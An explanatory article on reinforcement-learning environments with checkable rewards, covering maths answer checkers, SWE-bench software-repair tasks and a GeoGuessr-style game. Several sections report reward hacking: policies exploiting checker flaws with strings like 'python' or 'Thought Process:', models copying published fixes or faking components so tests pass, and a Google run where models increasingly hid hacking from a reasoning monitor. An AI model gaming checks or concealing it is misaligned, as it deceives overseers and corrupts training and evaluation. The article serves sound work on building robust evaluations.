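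Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. As in the 2022 experiments, the gold standard was a reward model, so the fit describes how a small model diverges from a large one. Human judges are less consistent than a reward model, though the law also held when the researchers added random errors to the preferences.

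Better feedback can delay the decline. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained proxies to imitate an expert model. A proxy that learned only from the expert's scores was over-optimised within 200 training steps. Updating it with new scores corrected it, but the policy soon exploited the updated version too. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was significantly harder to exploit, even though the policy gradient still used only the proxy's numerical score.

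## Maths questions with known answers

Maths benchmarks are the easiest to turn into environments, because each question comes with a short answer that a program can check. Researchers often use three of them. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder problems from competitions. Each has a training set of about 7,500 questions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. It adds only 30 questions a year, so researchers mostly keep it for testing.

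### From question to reward

One question in MATH-500, a test set of 500 MATH problems, asks how many whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. This works whenever $n$ divides 24, so the possible values are 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24, and the answer is 7. As an environment, the question needs one `reset` and one `step`:

```
class MathQuestion:
    question = "How many whole numbers n > 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power?"
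    answer = "7"

    def reset():
        return question + " Put your final answer in \boxed{}."

    def step(reply):
        found = last_match("\\boxed\{(.*?)\}", reply)
        reward = 1 if found and clean(found) == answer else 0
        return "", reward, True
```

In LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, `\boxed{}` draws a frame around an answer. Suppose the model lists the seven divisors and ends with `\boxed{7}`. The search pattern extracts the text between the braces, `clean` tidies it as in the capital-cities quiz, and the result equals "7". The reward is 1 and the episode ends. If the model also counts $n=1$, it answers 8 and gets 0. It also gets 0 if it writes "the answer is seven" without a box. A lucky guess of `\boxed{7}` gets 1, because the scorer doesn't check the reasoning.

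This scorer works for whole numbers but fails on fractions. Its pattern stops at the first closing brace, so from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` it extracts only `\frac{1`. Even with a better pattern, a text comparison would treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Practical checkers therefore standardise the notation, compare numbers within a tolerance, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal.

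### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave this method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They presented it as a simplified form of earlier methods and used it as the last stage of training for a family of open models. For GSM8K, their scorer compared the last number in the reply with the known answer and gave 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. They also used the MATH training set, scored in a similar way, and about 15,000 prompts whose instructions a program could check.

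RLVR modestly improved the 8-billion-parameter model, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, probably because it had little room to improve. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the checker's, but this made the results noisier, so they used the checker alone.

The Chinese company DeepSeek relied much more heavily on the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the company trained by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked solutions. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

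The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, with equal weight. For maths, the accuracy score came from comparing the final answer with the known one. The format score checked that the model had put its reasoning between the tags. Once every attempt in a group uses the tags, the format score no longer affects the advantages. DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model for these tasks, because its researchers had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

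Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 updates, that makes about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. (Early accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% instead of 77.9%, the figure before DeepSeek revised its paper.)

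The model's replies also grew much longer during training. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although the reward depended only on the answer and the tags. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a reply to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and reply length jumped, apparently because the old limit had been cutting off useful work.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward did not measure readability. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

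R1-Zero's AIME score was remarkable in early 2025. The strongest models now solve far harder mathematics, and GSM8K, MATH and AIME no longer distinguish well between them. Researchers still use all three to compare training methods on small models, where errors in the checker or the data can distort the results.

### When the checker is wrong

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used checkers without using a language model. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection was a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the checkers were configurations of the same library, yet they disagreed on about half the cases. In that library's default configuration for LaTeX, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.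 A few lines of code could fix most of these.

Real replies don't contain these variations in the same proportions, so Xin's figures don't show how many points a model would lose. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies, including some of real replies. In maths, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but on average these checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers.

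One of Xin's four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, which is reasonable for rounded decimals but not for whole numbers. When the correct value was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000, though it rejected all such answers for smaller values. AIME's answers are too small to trigger this flaw, so testing the checker on AIME would not reveal it.

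How much such errors harm training depends on whether the model can learn to exploit them. Suppose a checker rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct answers and accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong ones, at random. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference is

$$J=1-\rho^--\rho^+.$$

With 10% false rejections and 2% false acceptances, $J$ is 0.88. The model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. At $J=0$ the reward carries no information, and when $J$ is below zero the reward favours wrong answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives $J=0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed.

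Errors that the model can trigger are much more harmful. In another experiment in the survey, the checker for some arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted any reply that contained the word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model did not exploit a similar trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger gave too little advantage over honest attempts.

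False rejections can change a model's behaviour too. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

Developers can reduce false rejections by asking a second language model whether the reply matches the known answer. Such a model can recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, but it makes other mistakes. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model-based checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

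Some model-based checkers accept replies that contain no answer. Researchers have got them to approve a single colon, or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". In one training run, the policy learned to exploit this weakness, and 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". These checkers were given the correct answer, which judge models for open-ended tasks such as medical advice don't have.

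A common compromise is to run the rules first and send only the replies they reject to a second model. One such system, TinyV, raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The TinyV paper does not report how often the second model accepted wrong answers, so it is unclear how well the system resists exploitation.

Another approach is to train the checker on phrases that have fooled it. In one study, this reduced the average number of false acceptances in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses seen earlier. But when the researchers searched again, they found new phrases that fooled the improved checkers 9% to 31% of the time.

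### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A rising benchmark score normally suggests that the reward is teaching the model something. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that this can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 at the start, with five different rewards:

| Reward of 1 for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
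| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the original model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the reply | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding replies by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, even though a coin toss contains no information about the reply and its effects for and against any behaviour should cancel out on average. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random or wrong rewards.

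Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one batch can move the policy. Suppose the limit is 20% and a token has a probability of 0.85. The upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks an increase. Decreases stop having an effect once the probability falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.10 can reach both limits, 0.12 and 0.08. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even likelier, which strengthens the model's existing patterns of output. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards gave little or no improvement on average.

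Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. Training on random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Prompting the model to use code also improved its results, which suggests that writing code helps.

But writing code more often can't explain the whole gain. Even if the model wrote code every time, at the same accuracy as before, its score would rise only from 49.4% to 60.9%, or 11.5 points. Training with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, so the rest must have come from higher accuracy in answers with code, answers without it, or both.

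Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most reported starting scores that were far too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the original does with suitable prompts and settings. When the starting score is too low, training that only teaches a model to put its answer in a box can look like better reasoning. The 13.8-point gain from rewarding any boxed answer is consistent with this.

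Memorised questions are another possible cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly. In another of the paper's examples, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B saw the first 40% of the question about $2^{24}$, completed it word for word and answered 7.

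On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions. Similarly, it completed 20% of the AIME 2024 questions but none of the AIME 2025 ones. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models they used, the four rewards other than the one for correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

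Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. Only correct rewards brought steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in the pretraining data, is the main cause of the earlier gains. However, the new problems were long calculations with decimals, which differ from competition problems in more than novelty, and a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with them.

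The contamination and clipping explanations could also both be true. Clipping could strengthen existing behaviour, which could include remembered solutions.

A later paper, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), complicates both explanations. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly makes a model's outputs less varied. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it concludes that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal. They say it also reports gains on models outside the Qwen family and attributes these gains to the strength of the original model.

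*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of questions. The results depended sharply on whether a maths instruction came with the string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. This suggests that even without a real question, the prompt can bring out a useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

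Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The problem affects much of the field, because of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. A test of a new reward is more reliable if it includes control runs with random and format-only rewards, models from several families, and questions written after the models' training data was collected.

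### Questions that never run out

As a model improves, a fixed set of questions produces fewer of the mixed groups that GRPO learns from. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had trained on about 136,000 problems for more than 20,000 GPU hours. Further training on the same problems barely improved it.

A program can instead generate new questions and their answers as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues have the model write its own questions. They have no trusted answers to the maths questions, so they reward whichever answer is most common among the model's attempts. If the model usually makes the same mistake, this reinforces the mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe one long run with this kind of reward in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

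Zeng and colleagues avoid this by writing the question generators and checkers as ordinary programs. Their collection, RLVE-Gym, has 400 environments, each with a question template, a generator with adjustable difficulty, and a checker. In the sorting environment, for example, the generator makes a list of random numbers, and longer lists are harder. The model must sort the list without running code, and the checker compares its answer with the output of a sorting program.

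Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A generator makes a Sudoku by filling a grid correctly and then hiding some of the numbers. The checker only has to test the finished grid against the rules, so it can accept any valid solution without solving the puzzle itself. A generator can make a calculus problem by picking a function, differentiating it, and asking the model to recover the original. These environments can produce questions that their designers could not easily solve themselves.

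RLVE adjusts the difficulty of each environment separately:

1. Training starts at level 0.
2. Each new question comes from a level chosen at random within the current range.
3. When the model has made enough attempts at the highest level, the program checks its accuracy there. If it is at least 90%, the program adds a harder level.
4. Once the range reaches its maximum width, each new level at the top replaces the easiest one at the bottom.

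The adjustment matters because a suitable difficulty is hard to choose in advance. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base to sort only very short lists, it mastered them and stopped learning. With a very wide range of lengths, too few questions were at a useful level. After 400 steps of joint training on 256 environments, the highest difficulty ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of these levels, but models trained on it did worse than models trained with adaptive difficulty.

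Training on more environments also led to consistently better results when Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Even one environment can generate unlimited questions, but practising many skills was more useful than practising endless variations of one.

In the main experiment, training ProRL-1.5B-v2 on all 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points after about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing its original training raised the average by only 0.49 points after 3,600 GPU hours. The two runs differ in both their tasks and how difficulty is set, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. The experiment with fixed difficulty is better evidence for the benefit of adapting difficulty.

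Zeng and colleagues also compared RLVE with DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 maths problems. They trained another small model on each for the same number of steps. RLVE led to scores about two points higher on average, without using any problems written for the benchmarks. DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. Zeng and colleagues consider their collection much cheaper, but they wrote all 400 environments by hand and don't say how much that work cost.

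The first attempt used leading language models to write the environments. The models produced ambiguous questions, unreliable generators and checkers that failed on unexpected answers. They also struggled to find tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce.

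## Software repairs checked by unit tests

Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, so a scorer can't just compare a repair with a stored solution, but it can run the repaired program. Many software projects already have unit tests, which are short programs that call one part of the code and check the result. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses these tests to score repairs written by language models.

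### From a GitHub issue to a task

On the code-hosting site GitHub, people report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer with a fix submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that were merged, resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. According to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), this left 2,294 tasks. That is about one in 40 of the pull requests collected.

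Each task has four main parts:

- a snapshot of the repository (the project's files) from before the fix
- the text of the issue
- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the snapshot and should pass after a correct repair
- pass-to-pass tests, which pass on the snapshot and should still pass afterwards

The model gets the snapshot and the issue but not the tests. The task also includes the original fix, called the gold patch, which shows that a solution exists.

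OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces a short task from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, Django accepts usernames ending in a line break. Django checks usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` matches before a final line break as well as at the end of the text. The gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in both the ASCII and Unicode username validators.

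If a bug makes a validator accept names that end with a line break, a fail-to-pass test could check that the repaired validator rejects such a name. A validator that rejected every name would also pass this test, but it would fail any pass-to-pass test that uses an ordinary name.

Some SWE-bench tasks had vague issue texts or unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software developers to review 1,699 of the original tasks, and three developers checked each one. The 500 tasks kept after this review became SWE-bench Verified, which most developers of leading models then used to report progress.

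### One episode in a container

Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated environment that holds the repository and the libraries it needs. The model can run any command there without affecting other attempts. In pseudo-code, the environment looks like this:

```
class RepairTask:
    def reset():
        box = start_container(snapshot)
        return issue_text

    def step(command):
        if command != "submit":
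            return box.run(command), 0, False
        patch = box.changes()
        fresh = start_container(snapshot)
        fresh.apply(patch)
        fresh.install(hidden_tests)
        passed = fresh.run(fail_to_pass + pass_to_pass)
        return "", 1 if all(passed) else 0, True
```

Suppose the task is the username bug. `reset` starts the container and returns the issue. The model searches the repository for "UsernameValidator", and `step` returns the name of the file that contains it, a reward of 0 and `done` as false. The model opens the file and finds the two patterns. It writes a short script, which confirms that Django accepts "anna" followed by a line break. It then changes both patterns and reruns the script. Django now rejects the name, so the model submits its fix.

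The environment copies the model's changes into a fresh container, adds the hidden tests and runs them. If they all pass, the reward is 1. If the tests cover both validators and the model repaired only the ASCII one, the reward is 0.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the research group's own setup. The model gets one tool for shell commands and two for editing files, and after every turn the harness reports how many tokens the model has left. The container has no network access, and Epoch removes all project history after the issue because it includes the human fix. In the prompt, Epoch tells the model not to change the tests. A model that renamed a function and updated the visible tests to match might have written sensible code, but it would fail the hidden tests, which use the old name.

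The reward arrives only at the end, after what may be dozens of commands, and it gives no partial credit. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed would make it denser, but can favor doing nothing over fixing the bug. Suppose a task has one fail-to-pass test and 49 pass-to-pass tests. A model that changes nothing would score 0.98, while one that fixed the bug but broke two pass-to-pass tests would score 0.96. It would be better to give partial credit only for the fail-to-pass tests, and only if all the pass-to-pass tests still pass.

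### From evaluation tasks to training tasks

GitHub has far more than 12 projects with issues, fixes and tests, so developers could use the same method to build training sets. SWE-Gym, from 2024, was an early collection for training agents. Later collections changed the method to get more tasks.

R2E-Gym starts from changes in a project's history and generates the issue descriptions, so it doesn't need human-written issues. SWE-smith inserts bugs into working code and keeps the tests that catch them, which produced 88,130 tasks in eight languages. SWE-rebench V2 continues to collect real pull requests. Nebius' *Meet SWE-rebench-V2* describes a fully automated pipeline that has produced more than 32,000 runnable tasks in 20 languages. Using recent pull requests also makes it less likely that a model has seen them in its original training.

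These methods differ in how many repositories they cover and how many tasks they draw from each. Together AI combined the tasks that worked on its systems from three collections, 51,201 in all. SWE-smith supplied 37,221 tasks from 124 repositories, about 300 per repository. An earlier version of SWE-rebench supplied only 9,764 tasks, but from 1,577 repositories, about six each. In RLVE, training on more puzzle environments gave better results on new ones. If training on more repositories has a similar effect for repairs, the smaller set may be more useful than one would expect from its size.

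In July 2026, Prime Intellect released a common interface for 23 collections containing about 365,000 tasks. Its *Scaling Agentic RL* lists about 198,000 software engineering tasks, 28,600 command-line tasks, and 137,600 questions that require searching for information. Previously, each collection had its own harness, container format and grading scripts. Prime Intellect kept the original grading methods but gave every task the same functions, including ones to prepare the repository and compute the reward. It also hosts about 135,000 ready-made container images, because a training run may need to start a thousand containers at once.

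A developer selects a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified through the same interface as a training set such as SWE-smith, and can use either for evaluation or for training. Keeping the test tasks out of training is therefore up to the developer.

Prime Intellect checks tasks in two ways before it recommends a collection. It runs the tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, and removes tasks that count as solved without any changes. It then applies the gold patch, after which the tests should pass. If they don't, it retries up to ten times, to separate tests that fail occasionally from tasks that never work. The share of tasks that survived varied widely:

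| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym (subset) | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Most of the tasks removed from R2E-Gym had tests that depended on timing or the network. Prime Intellect dropped whole languages from SWE-rebench V2 because their container images didn't work, so the low share reflects the software around the tasks as much as the tasks themselves.

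The company then trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on the 17,202 remaining tasks in Scale-SWE, all in Python. The run took two days on six servers with Nvidia H200 chips. Throughout the run, the model solved between 39.8% and 55.4% of evaluation tasks on its first attempt, so training added at most about 16 points.

### Tests that accept wrong repairs

A correct repair must pass the developers' tests, but a wrong one may pass too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two causes. Some tests never run the code that the repair affects. Others run it but check too little, so a wrong repair that looks right can pass. In the username task, tests that checked only the ASCII validator would accept a repair that left the other validator broken.

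SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. As *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out, a repair can break a feature that those files don't cover and still count as correct.

The SWE-ABS researchers measured how often the tests in SWE-bench Verified pass wrong repairs by writing stronger tests. They first added tests for code that the original tests had missed, then generated plausible but wrong repairs and wrote tests to reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs that had passed the old ones, or about 20%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the repairs came from the 30 highest-ranked submissions and that all 30 changed rank under the new tests.

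The original tests were less reliable than a wrong-pass rate of 20% suggests. Thirty submissions to a 500-task benchmark make 15,000 attempts, of which about 3,959 had already failed the original tests. The new tests rejected about 2,184 more. If both sets of tests were right about every repair they rejected, about 6,143 attempts were wrong, and the original tests had accepted more than a third of them. That condition doesn't quite hold, because some of the original tests reject correct repairs and some of the new ones may too.

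Stronger tests can easily become unfair. SWE-ABS inspected all 500 tasks before its main evaluation and found 53 whose new tests depended on details of the gold patch. It revised or removed those tests.

Scale AI and Reflection AI found an extreme case of incomplete tests while repairing SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. One task required a new cache, which saves results for later use, but its tests checked only how the cache handled errors. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cache that never saved or found anything would have passed. This would add one undeserved point to a benchmark score, but in training the useless cache would receive the same reward as a working one, so the reward would not teach the model to write the working one.

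### Tests that reject correct repairs

A project's tests were meant to check one particular fix, and they may call new functions by the names that the author of that fix chose. Another programmer's correct solution can fail those tests because it uses different names.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, of three kinds:

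- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced details of the original fix. One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned. Repairs without a function of that name failed before the tests could even start.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked features that the issue didn't describe. One pull request to the algebra library SymPy had fixed three bugs, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.
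- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The audit covered tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so its 59.4% rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 tasks that the engineers didn't review may include more. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

SWE-Bench Pro had similar problems, although its makers had added written requirements to each issue. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. In October, Dan and colleagues published a revised version after repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks:

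| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests check something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading software or container decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

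These 480 tasks are 66% of the total, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to stop a script from running the whole project's tests. Excluding those tasks lowers the share to 35%. But some faulty grading files did produce wrong results. In 44 runs of the original version, the grading software could not install the hidden tests because the model had edited a file that the tests also changed.

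Dan and colleagues repaired unfair tasks by changing the instructions but not the tests. In one task, the model had to list the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test required "Sample", but following the instructions produced "Sample.app". The engineers added a sentence saying to remove the ".app" ending. When a repair of this kind arose from a flagged defect, a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, wrote a new program from the revised instructions. The repair counted only if this program passed the hidden tests. The researchers examined 27 repaired instructions, 18 of which were for tasks that every tested system had previously failed. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18.

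Checking a task with its gold patch can't reveal that a test is too narrow, because the original fix always uses the names the test expects. Prime Intellect acknowledges this limit of its checks and describes the wrongly failed repairs as noise in training. The harm depends on whether any attempts meet the hidden requirement. If none do, the whole group scores zero and the computation is wasted. If some do, GRPO rewards them over equally good repairs, and the model learns to imitate the original programmers' habits. A model that has memorized the original fix is the most likely to pass.

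### Solutions within reach

Some environments leave the answer where the model can find it. Early versions of SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro included later project history that contained the fix. Some training collections left their grading tests readable inside the container. This did no harm when the original developers used the container only to grade finished work, but a model in training works inside the container and can read any file there. Prime Intellect's versions hide this material until the episode ends.

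Network access creates the same problem, since the projects are public. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied the published solution in 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With access to GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Copying therefore added 114 tasks to its score, about 16 percentage points. The effect on training would be larger, because the environment would reward copying in all 351 cases, including the 237 the model could solve without it.

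Other rates are lower. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, or 5%, and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. With the network closed, several models occasionally faked a missing software component so that the tests would pass, but no model did this on more than three tasks. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, also blocked access to solutions, and 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 of its failures became passes.

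All these figures come from evaluations of finished models, but Prime Intellect has also seen models exploit the grading process in its own training runs. The company considers hiding the tests only a partial defence as long as the model and the scorer share a container. It plans to grade repairs in a separate container, as the pseudo-code above does. Dan and colleagues already do this for their main results, and it caught the faked components. Separate grading can't catch a fake that is part of the submitted repair, so they also inspect the repairs.

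Developers can also look for shortcuts in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but training can make this evidence less reliable. In a small training run at Google where the scorer could see the model's reasoning, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

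### Whether SWE-bench Verified still measures frontier models

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The two reasons to distrust further gains were the flawed tests and contamination, which also affects maths benchmarks.

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash supplied both the issue and the two corrected patterns for the username task described earlier when given only the task's identifier.

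Contamination and narrow tests make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, also from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1. A better programmer without that information could have failed. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

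Epoch AI still publishes results for SWE-bench Verified but labels the benchmark "Flawed". In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the project history.

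The revised SWE-Bench Pro fixes many of these defects, but the strongest models now solve almost all of it. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, Kimi K3 97.5% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, while the weakest of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. Dan and colleagues say that small differences at the top don't reflect differences in capability. On 51 harder tasks they selected, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, but these tasks don't separate the top four systems either, since each one is worth about two points. Because the projects and their fixes are public and older than the models, the models may also have memorised solutions, which blocking the network can't prevent.

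The benchmark is still useful for comparing smaller models and for comparing token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another, although its success rate differed by only 1.5 points. In training, where a model makes many attempts at every task, choosing the more efficient harness could halve the number of tokens a run needs.

Repairs of this kind are becoming too easy for training the strongest models, because few groups of attempts still include a failure. Newer collections therefore include work that is harder to specify. Senior SWE-Bench, one of the 23 collections in Prime Intellect's release, has 50 investigation and design tasks from projects in active use. Its scorer runs unit tests and can also have a judge model grade the work against a rubric.

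## A geography game scored by distance

A guess about a location can be wrong by one kilometre or by ten thousand, whereas a repair either passes its tests or fails them. In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a street scene, look around for clues and mark a point on a map. Closer guesses score more. *How to turn a game into an RL environment* (Kolavi, 2026) describes how Hugging Face built a version of the game with OpenEnv and trained a small vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to play it. The model became much better at locating scenes but stopped looking around.

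### One round of the game

Each episode starts on a road, at a point where someone has taken a 360-degree photograph. `reset` returns the first view, and the model then has twelve turns. It has eleven tools, five of which do most of the work:

- `look` turns the camera to a compass heading.
- `zoom` narrows the view, for example to read a distant sign.
- `move` walks along the road, as far as the photographs go.
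- `place_pin` marks a trial point on a world map and returns the country, region and nearest city at that point, along with its distance from earlier pins.
- `submit_guess` commits to a latitude and longitude and ends the episode.

In one recorded episode, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 zoomed in, turned, placed a pin, zoomed in further, walked down the road, turned again and submitted its guess. The walk command was for 15 metres, but the model moved only 2 because the environment can only move it to places with a photograph.

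The environment and the training software must use the same turn limit. In an early test, the environment's instructions stated a limit of 24 turns, but the training software stopped the model after 12. The model paced its work for 24 turns, and none of the six test episodes reached an answer. Every reward was zero, as it would have been if the model could not do the task at all.

Google's terms don't allow developers to store its street photographs in bulk, so Kolavi used Mapillary, an openly licensed collection from volunteers. Mapillary supplied 3,452 training tasks and 200 held-out tasks, which cover 73 countries.

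Mapillary's photographs come in sequences, with about 3.3 metres between consecutive pictures. A model trained on one picture and tested on the next could score well by remembering the street. To prevent this, no sequence supplies tasks to both the training and held-out sets, and no training task lies within 1 km of a held-out one.

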